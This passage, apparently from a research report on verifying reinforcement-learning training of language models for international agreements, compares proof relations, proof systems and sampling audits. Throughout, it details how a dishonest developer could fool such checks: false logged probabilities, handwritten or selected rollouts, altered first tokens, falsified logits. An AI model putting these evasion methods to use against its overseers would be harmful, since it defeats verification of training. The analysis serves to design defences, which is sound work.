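A run can train well with a nonzero discrepancy, but the average size of the discrepancy is a poor predictor of which runs will fail. Ke and colleagues measured an initial divergence of 3.76 for Qwen3-8B-Base, which collapsed, and 7.19 for Qwen3-1.7B, which was stable. Any limit on the initial average that excluded the first run would also exclude the second, so no single limit separates the collapses from the stable runs.

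The average also hides the few tokens where the mismatch is extreme. Yu and colleagues measured r, the trainer's odds for a token divided by the engine's, in a mixture-of-experts model after reinforcement learning. The mean of r was about 7, and its mean square was 9.2 million. A small number of tokens must account for almost all of the mean square, so the trainer and engine could still agree closely on most of the others.

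A check could instead limit the largest difference for any token. To accept every token that vLLM sampled honestly in the VeXact comparison, the limit would have to be about 1.0 in log-probability. A token could then pass with a probability of 0.20 in one program and 0.54 in the other, which would leave a dishonest developer considerable freedom.

The mismatch can also change during a run. Li and colleagues found that it stayed roughly fixed during training, but Qi and colleagues saw it grow before every collapse. A check that measured only the first few steps could therefore miss the period when the mismatch is most harmful.

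Most of these experiments trained models of 0.6 to 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with few repeated runs, so they cannot give a safe limit for a frontier model. They also tested only accidental rounding errors. A dishonest developer could choose errors that all push the model in the same direction, and none of the experiments measured how much such errors could change a model while keeping the average difference small.

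## Five statements a proof could make

A tolerance is one of several ways to write a relation that an honest run can satisfy. The table gives five such relations for a reinforcement learning step. No published work contains this list. The relations and calculations below are new derivations from the update formula, except where a source is named.

| Statement | Condition on the rollouts | Condition on the update |
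|---|---|---|
| (1) One program | The program drew every token with a fixed seed | It follows the same program's gradient exactly |
| (2) Two programs | The inference engine drew every token with a fixed seed | It follows the trainer's gradient exactly, corrected with the engine's probabilities |
| (3) Logged data | Only a commitment to the tokens and their logged probabilities | It follows exactly from the logged data |
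| (4) Tolerance | The logged probabilities are close to recomputed ones | As in (3), or close to it |
| (5) Statistical test | The batch as a whole resembles the committed model's output | As in (3) |

All five statements also require two conditions. Each step must start from the committed weights that the previous step produced. Otherwise a developer could present pieces of different runs as one run, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls a "glue-ing" attack. The proof must also recompute the rewards and advantages with a committed reward function. "Program" here includes the kernels, the order of additions, the rounding and the type of GPU.

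Relations (2) to (5) write U for the update with truncated importance sampling:

U(θ, y, q) = θ + α · A · Σₜ min(pₜ/qₜ, 2) · ∇ log pₜ

### (1) One program samples and trains

The strictest relation uses a single program F for both halves of the step, with a seed r that nobody can change after sampling starts:

y = Sample(F, θ, x, r)

θ′ = θ + α · A · Σₜ ∇ log F(yₜ | hₜ)

An honest run satisfies this statement if the engine and the trainer do the same arithmetic, the backward pass gives identical results when repeated, and the engine samples with the trainer's current weights. Matched kernels make the arithmetic the same, but only if the engine and the trainer use the same type of GPU. In tests of the inference system *EigenAI* (2026), outputs always matched between two H100 servers and never between an A100 and an H100.

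An ordinary production run fails because even rare mismatches add up over many tokens. Let m be the share of tokens for which F, given the recorded text and the seed, picks the same token as the engine. If mismatches are independent, a rollout of T tokens matches throughout with probability mᵀ, which is about 37 percent for m = 0.999 and T = 1,000. For a step with 1,024 such rollouts to pass half the time, F and the engine could disagree on only about one token in 1.5 million. Mismatches probably cluster where several tokens are likely to come next, so somewhat more rollouts would match than the formula gives.

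A developer could drop the rollouts that fail and train on the rest, but this would change what the model learns. At the same match rate, only about 0.005 percent of 10,000-token rollouts would match throughout, so almost all the surviving text would be short.

A dishonest developer can manipulate little under this relation, because the seed and the weights determine every token, and the tokens determine the update. The developer still chooses the prompts and the reward function, so the verifier has to inspect those separately. If the model uses tools, the developer also supplies the tools' replies, which become part of the context for later tokens. The verifier cannot tell by rerunning the model whether a web page really contained the recorded reply.

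The log is short. It needs the prompts, seeds and tool replies, and anyone with the weights can regenerate the rest.

### (2) Two committed programs

The next relation accepts that production systems use two programs and names both. Q is the engine's program, θᵥ is the version of the weights that the engine held, and Bₜ is the state of the batch when it drew token t:

(yₜ, qₜ) = Draw(Q, θᵥ, hₜ, r; Bₜ) for every t

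θ′ = U(θ, y, q)

Draw returns a token and its probability. The witness includes the seed, the weight version and the batch states. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues sketch a similar condition, with committed seeds and reproducible rollouts, as a future extension of their proposal for pre-training.

An honest run can satisfy this relation with its usual fast kernels, as long as the engine uses no atomic adds and the trainer's backward pass repeats exactly. The main difficulty is recording the batch. In principle, Bₜ could include the full text of every other request, but MIRI found that much less was enough. In its experiments with vLLM and Hugging Face's software, the result for the request under study changed with the number of other requests but never with their text.

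MIRI lists what a verifier needs to reproduce an output bit for bit:

- the type of GPU
- the exact weights, in the number format the engine used
- how the GPUs shared the model, separately for prefill and decoding
- the versions of the software and any custom kernels
- the batch size at each forward pass

If one pass mixes prefill with decoding, the log must also include each request's phase and length. Everything except the batch data usually stays fixed during a rollout. If 1,000 rollouts share 10,000 decoding passes, the log needs 10,000 batch sizes, one per pass, which take up 40 kilobytes at four bytes each.

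Some 8-bit kernels rescale several requests together. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) also point out in *DiFR* that some mixture-of-experts models limit how many tokens each expert accepts, so the other requests in a batch can affect which experts a token uses. In both cases, the witness has to contain the text of the other requests as well as the batch size. This is less of a burden in reinforcement learning, because those requests are usually rollouts from the same run, which the developer has to commit to anyway.

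Atomic adds are a harder obstacle, because even a complete log of the inputs doesn't make the result reproducible. MIRI found them only in certain kernels for integer-quantized models. A quantized copy of Qwen3-8B gave identical results on every run with one kernel, but its results varied between runs with another.

If the engine quantizes its weights, the relation also has to prove that the quantized copy came from the committed weights. Otherwise a developer could sample with a different model and call it a quantized copy.

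*RollVerify* (2026) describes a training method that pauses long responses and resumes them after the weights have changed, so one rollout can contain segments from several versions of the model. The log must give the weight version for each segment. It must also record whether the engine recomputed its KV cache when it resumed, because an old cache would make the new tokens depend on the old weights as well as the new ones.

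A developer who can fill in the batch sizes afterwards has some freedom to choose the response. If a rollout has ten positions where the token depends on which of two batch sizes the developer enters, there could be up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions to choose from. The relation can remove most of this freedom by requiring each batch size to equal the number of rollouts in that forward pass. If 200 rollouts took part in a pass, all of them must give a batch size of 200.

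This count can also expose hidden work. MIRI is concerned with an operator who secretly processes extra requests alongside the declared ones. With ordinary kernels, the extra requests can change the rounding of the declared outputs, and a verifier who reproduces those outputs would notice. Batch-invariant kernels remove this trace, so a regulator might prefer ordinary kernels, even though batch-invariant ones make the relation simpler. The trace is not always reliable, because some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results, and in prefill the batch size stopped mattering for texts longer than about 4,000 tokens.

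### (3) The update follows from logged data

A developer can avoid proving the sampling by committing to the tokens y and the logged probabilities q, and proving only

θ′ = U(θ, y, q)

An honest run satisfies this statement with any inference engine if the trainer's arithmetic is reproducible. The log contains the tokens, one probability per token, the rewards and the weights. It does not need to include seeds or batch sizes.

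Similar statements exist for supervised fine-tuning, where people supply the training text. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), an accepted proof shows that some batches and optimizer states satisfy the declared training program within stated numerical tolerances. In *ReplayAudit* (2026), the company doing the training commits to every step, and an auditor later reruns a random selection of steps instead of checking a cryptographic proof. These systems suit supervised training because the client can fix the dataset in advance. In reinforcement learning, the developer produces the dataset during the run, and this relation does not constrain how the developer does so.

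A dishonest developer can log a false q. Since q lies between 0 and 1, the weight min(p/q, 2) can take any value from p to 2. For a token with p = 0.30 and a true q of 0.25, the correct weight is 1.2. Logging q = 1 lowers the weight to 0.30, and logging 0.15 or less raises it to 2. For a token with p = 0.01, the developer can choose any weight from 0.01 to 2, a 200-fold range.

A false q can determine which parts of a rewarded response the model learns from, although it cannot reverse the sign of the advantage. A developer who wants to strengthen a habit expressed in ten of the response's tokens can give those tokens a weight of 2 and the others their minimum weight. Without a cap, a false q of 0.0003 would give the token with p = 0.30 a weight of 1,000. The cap, which developers introduced to reduce noise, also limits this fraud. The relation should reject any logged q above 1, which would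 push the weight below p.

Some training systems do not use q in the update. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on rollouts from volunteers' computers. Their trainer recomputes the log-probabilities with its own weights at the start of each optimization step. False values of q would therefore not change the update, though false tokens still would.

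False tokens are the more serious problem. If the developer writes the responses by hand, the relation certifies supervised training on text the developer chose. With GRPO, the developer can also write the other responses in the group, which changes how much a chosen response counts. In a group of eight, a correct response has an advantage of 2.65 if the other seven are wrong, but only 0.38 if just one is wrong. The developer can therefore make a correct response count seven times as much by writing seven wrong responses instead of one.

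Recomputing the rewards does not prevent this. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes an audit of reinforcement learning in simulated environments. A verifier repeats each recorded action and checks that the environment returns exactly the recorded state and reward. According to the paper, this check does not certify the original training process or the honesty of the program that wrote the log.

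*Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls a declaration faithful if running the declared workload produces the claimed result, and unique if nobody could feasibly have produced the declaration without running that workload. A proof of the update from logged data establishes faithfulness for the weights but not uniqueness, because a developer can produce the tokens without running the sampler.

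### Importance weights and the origin of the data

It may seem that the weight p/q already deals with data from the wrong source, since its purpose is to correct for a different sampling distribution. The correction depends on an assumption about where the tokens came from. Let gᵥ be how often token v actually appears at a position, whatever produced it. The expected contribution to the gradient, leaving the cap aside, is

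Σᵥ gᵥ (pᵥ/qᵥ) aᵥ ∇ log pᵥ

This equals the trainer's gradient if g = q, because the two then cancel. But the formula uses q, a number in the log, and not g, which depends on how the developer produced the text.

The token with p = 0.30 and q = 0.25 has a weight of 1.2. If the developer samples honestly, the token appears on average 25 times in 100 draws, and the weight raises its count to the desired 30. A dishonest developer writes the token all 100 times and logs the same q, so its weighted count is 120. Each line of the dishonest log could also appear in an honest one, because a token's probability can't be determined from a single draw.

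A verifier could instead check whether the uncapped weights average 1. They do for honest samples, because Σᵥ qᵥ(pᵥ/qᵥ) is the sum of the trainer's probabilities. But the developer can easily defeat this check by running the trainer over the handwritten text and logging q = p, which makes every weight exactly 1.

The gradient estimate can also be right when another company's model wrote the responses. If the developer logged that model's true probabilities, the importance weights would correct for the difference on average, provided they aren't capped. The same is true of any source that gives every token a nonzero probability, so the verifier has to check the sampling itself to learn where the text came from.

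### (4) Logged and recomputed values agree within a tolerance

The tolerance relation adds a limited check of this kind. A reference program recomputes each token's probability from the weights the engine held. If the recomputed value is p̂ₜ, the relation requires

|log qₜ − log p̂ₜ| ≤ ε for every t

θ′ = U(θ, y, q)

This removes most of the freedom to log a false q. With ε = 0.01, each logged probability must be within about 1 percent of the recomputed one. If the token with p = 0.30 has p̂ = 0.25, its weight must be between 1.188 and 1.212.

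Small errors can still add up over a response. If every log-probability is off by 0.01 in the same direction, the total over 1,000 tokens is 10, and the probability of the whole response is wrong by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Independent errors of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel, leaving a typical total of about 0.3 and a factor of 1.4. A limit on the total would catch errors that all go in the same direction, but it would have to be loose, because errors in an honest run do not always cancel. In the experiments with a quantized engine, the total for a long response reached 8.9.

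An honest BF16 run would also exceed a limit of 0.01 per token. In the VeXact comparison, vLLM's rollouts would have needed a limit of about 1.0 to pass. With that limit, the developer can give the token in the example any weight from 0.44 to the cap of 2, which is nearly as much freedom as with no check.

A tolerance on the new weights θ′ has a similar weakness. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying training, reruns a segment of the run and measures how far the result is from the committed weights, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. Suppose a check of this kind accepts an error in each step of up to 1 percent of the step's length. Over 1,000 steps of equal length, random errors would add up to about a third of one step, but a developer who always pushes in the same direction could move the weights by ten steps.

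A check that allows for rounding cannot detect errors smaller than its threshold. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) tested a randomized check of this kind for matrix multiplication by corrupting a single entry of the result. The check never detected corruption below the threshold. A smaller threshold would catch more tampering but also reject more honestly computed results.

The tolerance relation does not solve the problem of handwritten text. After writing a response, the developer can run the correct model over it, log the probabilities it computes and pass even with a very small ε. Karvonen and colleagues make this point about checks that compare a model's internal activations. A match shows that the model can reproduce those values from the text, which they call "reconstructability", but not that the model generated the text. Such attacks have occurred in practice. Templar Research's *grail-v0*,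 a report on a network that pays participants for rollouts, describes how some participants could generate text with a smaller model and then run the required model over the finished text to get valid values.

The log for this relation contains the tokens, their probabilities and the weight versions. The relation does not require batch sizes and works across different GPUs, so it suits networks of volunteers better than an exact relation does.

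### (5) A batch passes a statistical test

A verifier can also judge many tokens together. With S for a score computed from a batch of n rollouts, the relation is

S(y¹, …, yⁿ; θᵥ, r) ≤ τ

θ′ = U(θ, y, q)

where τ is a threshold that the verifier sets in advance. Karvonen and colleagues formulate such a test for inference. The verifier computes the logits for the recorded text and adds the random numbers that the shared seed determines. If the recorded token has the highest total, its score is 0. Otherwise its score is the difference between the highest total and its own. For example, if the highest total is 5.02 and the recorded token has 5.00, rounding could easily explain the score of 0.02. A handwritten token with a total of 1.50 would score 3.52. The verifier averages the scores and chooses τ from runs on trusted hardware.

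The seed makes this test much stronger than one based only on probabilities. So many responses have typical probabilities that a developer could choose freely among them and still pass the weaker test. Karvonen and colleagues found that, with a shared seed, the verifier and the provider picked the same token more than 98 percent of the time. When they did not, there were usually only two or three alternatives.

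An honest run can fail the test by chance. If the test wrongly rejects 1 percent of honest batches and is applied at each of 1,000 steps, about ten steps will fail, and the chance that the whole run passes is only 0.004 percent. For 99 percent of honest runs to pass, the test could reject only about one honest batch in 100,000, so the verifier would have to raise the threshold or use larger batches. A cryptographic proof would not remove this uncertainty, because it would establish only that the score was below the threshold.

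A test on the average score can also miss a few false tokens. Karvonen and colleagues cap the score of each token so that rare outliers do not dominate. Suppose the cap is 5, honest tokens score 0.001 on average, and the threshold for the average is 0.003. A batch of 10,000 honest tokens then has a total score of 10, and a batch of that size passes with a total of up to 30. The developer could replace any four tokens with arbitrary ones and still pass, because each replacement adds at most 5.

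Changing four tokens can matter if they come at the start of a response. The developer can insert a hint or part of the answer there, then sample the rest normally from the model. Every later token matches the seed, given the altered text before it. Templar Research encountered this attack in its network, where participants changed the first few tokens of a response to give away the answer. The model no longer needed to reason, and its responses became much shorter.

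Rules for single rollouts can also reject honest work. Jaghouar and colleagues reject a response that ends with an end marker if the model gave that marker a probability of 10 percent or less. The rule discourages volunteers from stopping early to save computation. But when the marker has a probability of 5 percent, an honest sampler will draw it one time in 20 on average, and the rule will reject those responses.

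The log must contain the tokens, the weight versions, the rewards and any logged probabilities used in the update. The stronger test also needs the seeds. *SciCheck* concludes that statistics alone cannot show that a developer computed a submitted training run, and combines its statistical tests with recomputation of randomly chosen segments.

### Selecting rollouts

Even if the committed model generated every rollout, the developer may have generated many more and kept only some. Suppose one response in 100 praises a certain product, and the developer wants a group of eight that all do. Sampling about 800 responses is enough. The committed model did generate each of the eight, the probabilities are correct, and each response matches its seed. The set would satisfy all five relations if the developer could choose the seeds afterwards.

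Importance weights do not correct for this either. The log records q(y), the probability that the engine writes response y in one attempt. After selection, responses that praise the product appear 100 times as often as q(y) implies, so their weights should be 100 times smaller. The gradient is therefore biased even though every entry in the log is true.

The remedy is to fix the seeds before the developer can see what they produce. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) does this for ordinary training by deriving the random numbers from the latest block of a blockchain, which nobody can predict. A developer who has prepared a training run in advance cannot use it, because it will have the wrong random numbers. For reinforcement learning, the seed of rollout j for prompt i could be

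rᵢⱼ = Hash(b, i, j)

where b is a public random value that appears after the developer has committed to the weights and prompts. The order is important. If b were known first, the developer could change the last bit of one weight, see what rollouts resulted and repeat this until they were convenient.

*SciCheck* and *ReplayAudit* choose which parts of a run to check using random values that appear after the developer's commitments, so the developer cannot know in advance which parts will go unchecked and cheat only there. But the developer commits after the rollouts exist, so this randomness does not stop anyone from selecting rollouts before the commitments are made.

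In Jaghouar and colleagues' network, a volunteer's address, the training step and the number of previous submissions determine a seed, which selects the problems the volunteer must work on. The number rises only with a submission, so a volunteer cannot get an easier problem within the same step by withholding an answer. However, the seed does not determine the tokens, so by itself it does not prevent a volunteer from answering the same problem many times and submitting the most convenient answer.

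Fixed seeds help only if the relation checks the tokens against them. The one-program and two-program relations make this check exactly, and a seeded statistical test makes it approximately. The relations based on logged data or a tolerance contain no seed, so a developer could select rollouts freely under either.

A relation also cannot simply forbid discarding rollouts, because honest developers do it routinely. Templar Research's network produces three to four times as many rollouts as its trainer can use. The trainer removes groups with equal rewards, ranks the rest by reward per token and by how much their advantages vary, and keeps only the best. Li and colleagues warn that filtering by reward, or postponing long responses to a later batch, makes the batch's composition depend on the results, so the batch is no longer a plain sample from q.

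The relation can allow this if it includes the selection rule. The developer commits to the rollouts for every seed, including those the trainer will discard, and proves that the training batch is what the rule selects from the full set. The rule must use only recorded quantities. A verifier can easily check a limit of 20,000 tokens per response, but a limit of ten minutes depends on how fast the developer's machines ran, so the verifier would have to trust the recorded times.

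## Proof systems for floating-point computation

Each of the five relations requires a proof to check some arithmetic, but most proof systems cannot check the arithmetic that GPUs perform. These proof systems work in a finite field, the whole numbers from 0 to P − 1 for some large prime P. After every sum or product, they keep only the remainder on division by P. This arithmetic has no rounding, so the order of additions never matters.

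### Why proofs use whole numbers

Many proof systems for machine learning rely on the sum-check protocol, which lets a verifier confirm a long sum without adding it up. Suppose a prover claims that the values of

g(x₁, x₂) = (2 + x₁)(1 + 3x₂)

add up to 25 when x₁ and x₂ each take the values 0 and 1. The protocol removes one variable per round:

- The prover sends p₁(x) = 10 + 5x, which is the sum over x₂ with x₁ left open. The verifier checks that p₁(0) + p₁(1) = 25, picks a random challenge, say 7, and computes p₁(7) = 45.
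- The prover sends p₂(x) = 9 + 27x, which is g with x₁ set to 7. The verifier checks that p₂(0) + p₂(1) = 45, picks another challenge, say 4, and computes p₂(4) = 117.
- The verifier computes g(7, 4) directly and also gets 117.

A prover who claims the sum is 26 must send a first polynomial that differs from the correct one, such as 10 + 6x. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and this one crosses the correct line at 0, so any other challenge leaves the prover with another false claim to defend. Liang and colleagues use a field with about 2²⁵⁵ elements, which makes it practically impossible for a random challenge to land on the crossing point. A sum with a billion terms takes 30 rounds, and the same method can check whole matrix products.

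This reasoning needs exact equality. If rounding could turn 25 into 25.01, the verifier would have to reject honest provers or accept small errors. Designers therefore usually convert the model to fixed-point numbers. They multiply every value by a public scale and round the result to a whole number. With a scale of 1,000, a weight of 0.1234 becomes 123. The product of two such numbers has a scale of 1,000,000, so the prover divides it by 1,000 and proves that the remainder lies in the allowed range.

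Functions such as exponentials need another technique, the lookup argument. The prover and verifier both build a table of correct input-output pairs, and the prover shows that every pair in the computation appears in the table. A table covering every possible input would be too large, so the prover splits the input into digits. For example, exp(−37) is exp(−30) times exp(−7), so the prover can look up the first factor in a small table for tens and the second in a small table for units.

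The proof certifies the fixed-point model, which gives each token a third probability, alongside the engine's q and the trainer's p. A rollout from vLLM can fail under this third function just as it can under the trainer's. Small updates can also be lost to rounding, because with a scale of 65,536 neighbouring values are about 0.000015 apart, while a typical reinforcement learning update is about 0.000001. The proof would need a larger scale for the weights than for the other values.

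A developer could avoid the third function by using integers for both sampling and training. Some GPUs can multiply 8-bit integers and add the products in 32 bits. The sum of up to about 133,000 such products always fits, so it is exact in any order and does not depend on the batch size or the number of GPUs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues mention this option but note that no frontier model uses 8-bit integers throughout pre-training. Softmax and normalization would also need exact integer versions.

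### What fixed-point systems prove and what they cost

zkLLMPoT, the system that Liang and colleagues presented in October 2026, proves one evaluation of a finished model. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the loss on a text, and a range of acceptable values. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor reveals the test sequences, so the developer cannot adapt the model to them. The developer then runs the model on the sequences and proves the result.

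For 512 tokens, proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Verification takes less than half a second. Liang and colleagues added up separate measurements for each operation, on synthetic numbers, instead of timing one complete proof. Softmax accounts for more than half of the proving time in the smaller models. Committing to the weights takes about two more minutes per billion parameters, but the developer does this only once.

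Fixed-point rounding does little harm in this application. Liang and colleagues cite earlier work in which further training on biomedical text lowered a model's loss from 1.32 to 0.99, a change much larger than their rounding error. Rounding matters more in sampling, because a tiny change in a probability can select a different token. The proof also doesn't cover training, so a developer could copy another company's weights and still prove that the model scores well.

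*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a LoRA training step, including the forward pass, the gradients and the update, for a single training example. LoRA fine-tunes a model by freezing each original weight matrix W and training two small matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W. In the tests, LoRA changed only one type of matrix in each layer. The system, since renamed VeriLoRA, handles models of up to 13 billion parameters on one A100 GPU.

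Its loss is the usual negative log-probability of each token used in supervised training. The corrected reinforcement learning update uses the gradient of the same log-probability, multiplied by an advantage and an importance weight. A similar system could therefore prove the update from logged data with little extra arithmetic per token. However, the new weights would come from the fixed-point computation, so the developer would have to continue the run from them.

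The rollouts also need a proof. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves all the tokens of a generated response. It saves work by certifying the finished sequence instead of repeating the generation inside the proof. Spreading the work over several machines raised the proving speed to 1,855 tokens per minute.

| System | What it proves | Proving | Commitments | Verification |
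|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | One evaluation on 512 tokens, 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds | About half an hour, once per model | Under 0.5 seconds |
| Liao and colleagues | One fine-tuning example, OPT-13B | 249 seconds | 554 seconds | 3.7 seconds |
| Gailly and colleagues | Generated text, Gemma 3 | 86 tokens per minute | Not given separately | 1 to 3.7 seconds |

These proof systems are far too slow for a large reinforcement learning run. At 803 seconds per example, a step with 1,024 rollouts would occupy one A100 for about nine and a half days, even if the rollouts were no longer than the test examples. If each rollout had 10,000 tokens, proving the sampling at 1,855 tokens per minute would take almost four days. Both calculations assume that proving time grows in proportion to the amount of data.

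### Writing floating-point rounding as constraints

In a June 2026 paper, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design for proving the floating-point computation itself in the pre-training of dense models. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months.

Before training, the developer publishes a hash of a private specification of the training procedure, the dataset and the initial weights. During training, the GPUs compute Merkle roots of six arrays in every layer. A Merkle root is a short commitment to a large array that lets the developer later open any single entry without revealing the others. An auditor's device on the network also hashes the traffic between servers, which makes it harder to invent a consistent record of a run that never happened.

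After the commitments are fixed, the auditor picks parts of the run to check. The developer repeats those parts on a GPU and passes the intermediate values to a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a program that executes another program and proves the result. The virtual machine compares the values with the Merkle roots and checks the arithmetic that connects them, without repeating the training.

A finite field can describe rounding if the rounding rule becomes a set of equations and conditions on whole numbers, or constraints. Take the BF16 addition 256 + 1. BF16 numbers between 256 and 512 are 2 apart, so each of them equals 2m for a whole number m. The prover supplies m and a remainder e, and the proof checks three conditions:

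257 = 2m + e

−1 ≤ e ≤ 1

if e is 1 or −1, then m is even

The values m = 128 and e = 1 satisfy all three conditions, so 256 is the correct result. The values m = 129 and e = −1, which would give 258, fail the last one.

A complete circuit must also split each number into its sign, exponent and fraction, and align the exponents before an addition. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that one multiply-add, which multiplies two BF16 numbers and adds the product to a 32-bit running sum, takes about 90 constraints. They give a range of 50 to 150 and have not measured the figure.

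The estimate assumes that the GPU rounds to 32 bits after each addition. *Hawkeye* found that an H100's tensor cores instead add 16 products and the running total in one stage. A proof based on the simpler rule would therefore reject some honest results. The proposal lists an exact description of each GPU's arithmetic as an open problem. A circuit for the H100's real behaviour could need more or fewer than 90 constraints.

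### Why Freivalds' check rejects correct products

There are too many multiply-adds to check, even at 90 constraints each. One matrix product in one layer of Llama 3.1 405B needs about 550 billion of them, or about 5 × 10¹³ constraints. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume that a GPU can prove about a million constraints per second. At that rate, 1,024 GPUs would need roughly 14 hours for this one product.

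With exact arithmetic, a verifier can use Freivalds' check to test whether C = AB. The verifier picks a random vector r and checks whether A(Br) = Cr. This requires three matrix-vector products, which take much less computation than multiplying A by B. If C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ.

Rounding makes them differ even if C is right. Let A be the single row (256, 1, 1), and let B have the columns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1). In BF16, the product C is (256, 2), which is also the exact answer. With r = (1, 1), the right-hand side is

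Cr = 256 + 2 = 258

On the left, Br is (1, 1, 1), so

A(Br) = (256 + 1) + 1 = 256

The check rejects a correct product because it groups the additions differently.

Doing the check in exact arithmetic does not help. If the first column of B is (1, 1, 0), the exact sum is 257, but a GPU that correctly rounds to BF16 returns 256. The proof would have to account for every rounding inside the sum, which would bring back most of the work the check was meant to avoid. The exact integers would also be too large for the field that the proposal uses, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that handling them in pieces would make each operation take about 121 times as much computation.

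### Random samples and a single altered token

The proposal therefore checks a random sample of entries. For each matrix product, the auditor picks 4,605 entries after the developer has committed to the result, and the proof recomputes each entry in full. If a fraction f of the entries is wrong, k samples miss all of them with probability

(1 − f)ᵏ

If 1 percent of the entries are wrong, the probability that 4,605 samples include none of them is about 10⁻²⁰. If 0.1 percent are wrong, it takes 46,052 samples to reach the same probability.

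Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that, with sampling, proving a full training step of Llama 3.1 405B would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost about $14,000. They suggest an audit that combines proofs of ten full steps with thousands of smaller checks, at an estimated cost of $326,000, or about 0.3 percent of a $100 million training budget. No one has yet proved the gradient computation of a complete language model in native floating-point arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this the riskiest part of the plan and say that a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol.

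The check is weaker for attention. A fused attention kernel never writes its intermediate results to main memory, so the proof has to recompute a whole attention sum for every sampled output. To limit this computation, the proposal uses only 500 samples. If 1 percent of the entries were wrong, the samples would miss all of them about 0.7 percent of the time.

Checking a random sample of matrix entries works well against widespread tampering, but a dishonest developer may need to change only one token. Suppose the developer replaces a token in a rollout and then runs the model honestly on the altered text. Every matrix entry is correct for that text, and the only false claim is that the sampler chose the token. Even if the auditor checked every entry, the replacement would not be detected.

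The auditor would also need to check the token choices. A step with 1,024 rollouts of 10,000 tokens contains about ten million of them. If the developer altered only one token, a random sample of 4,605 would have a 0.045 percent chance of including it. Even if the developer altered one token in every rollout, the sample would have a 63 percent chance of missing them all.

Even if the auditor checked every choice against the committed logits, the developer could falsify one logit so that the desired token is chosen. For 2,048 tokens and a vocabulary of 152,000, the model's last layer produces 311 million logits, so a sample of 4,605 would include the false one about once in 68,000 audits. The auditor could always recompute the chosen token's logit, but the developer could then lower the logits of the tokens that scored above it. If there was only one such token, the developer would need to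 falsify only one logit.

The hints that some participants inserted in Templar Research's network showed that a single token can have a large effect. To rule out such changes, a proof has to cover every token choice and the logits used to make it.

The same limit applies to whole steps. If an auditor checks 1,000 of 100,000 steps, a single bad step has a 99 percent chance of escaping detection. If 1 percent of all steps are bad, the chance of missing them all is only 0.004 percent. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the guarantee as detection, not certainty. That guarantee suits the first use they have in mind, enforcing limits on the total computation in a training run, because a developer who exceeds such a limit by much has to cheat at many steps.

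### The cost of repeatable training

The developer can open a commitment only by reproducing exactly the same bits, so the trainer has to be deterministic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the overhead of determinism on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with FSDP on eight H100 GPUs. They fixed the matrix multiplication algorithm and the order of additions between GPUs, and used FlashAttention's deterministic backward pass.

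| Sequence length | Ordinary step | Deterministic step | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 tokens | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
| 8,192 tokens | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

Almost all the overhead comes from the gradient of attention, and it grows with the length of the text. Rollouts for reasoning models are often longer than 8,192 tokens, so the overhead in reinforcement learning could exceed the measured range.

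Tensor parallelism could add more overhead. In tests of large exchanges between GPUs in one server, the fastest method did not always add numbers in the same order, and the deterministic alternatives lost 64 to 89 percent of the bandwidth. The paper proposes a custom kernel to avoid this loss. It also estimates that hashing the intermediate arrays would add 0.5 to 1.5 percent, which brings the total overhead without tensor parallelism to between 2 and 10 percent.

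### The plan for reinforcement learning

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave reinforcement learning as an open problem but outline a solution. The developer commits to a seed for every rollout and to sampling settings such as the temperature. In their account, the committed weights and seed determine the response, so a proof can compare that response with the recorded one. The proof also covers the reward function, any reference model and PPO's per-token clipping. They suggest starting with mathematics or code, where a fixed program can compute the reward.

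The specification must fix the engine's kernels, GPU type and batch state as well as the weights and seed. Thinking Machines Lab's test with the Feynman prompt showed that the weights and seed alone do not determine a response.

Most of these additions are straightforward. The proposed specification already records the trainer's summation order, GPU model and library versions, and a second set of entries could record the same details for the engine. The batch is harder to include because the specification fixes the dimensions of every matrix product, while an engine's matrices shrink as rollouts finish. The developer would have to use batch-invariant kernels or log the batch size at every pass. The measured overhead comes from training alone, so it includes neither of these measures.

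The seeds also have to come from a public source of randomness after the developer commits to the weights. A developer who writes the seeds into a private specification could choose convenient ones, at least for the first step.

The network device cannot replace a proof of sampling, because although it could record the rollouts as they travel from the engine to the trainer, a server that reads prepared text from a disk could send the same data. If the plan includes the engine's details and suitable seeds, it becomes a version of the two-program relation, and the proof has to recompute the engine's arithmetic for every rollout it checks.

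### A sum-check protocol with a tolerance

*Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025; published at EUROCRYPT 2026) describes a protocol that tolerates rounding errors instead of reproducing them. The prover and verifier work with real or complex numbers and check that two values are close, so the proof does not depend on the order of additions.

Let v be the number of variables and δ the tolerance. In round k, the verifier accepts the prover's polynomial pₖ if

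|pₖ₋₁(rₖ₋₁) − (pₖ(0) + pₖ(1))| ≤ δ / 2ᵏ⁻¹

where rₖ₋₁ is the previous challenge. In the first round, the claimed total takes the place of pₖ₋₁(rₖ₋₁). After the last round, the verifier compares pᵥ(rᵥ) with the true value of g, with a tolerance of δ/2ᵛ. In the earlier example, a prover with rounding errors might send 10.02 + 5x, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 25.04. With δ = 0.1, this passes the first round.

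The soundness theorem concerns claims that are wrong by more than some amount Δ, which is larger than δ. The verifier accepts such a claim with probability at most

vd/|S| + 2ᵛ · ((v + 1) · δ/Δ)^(1/c)

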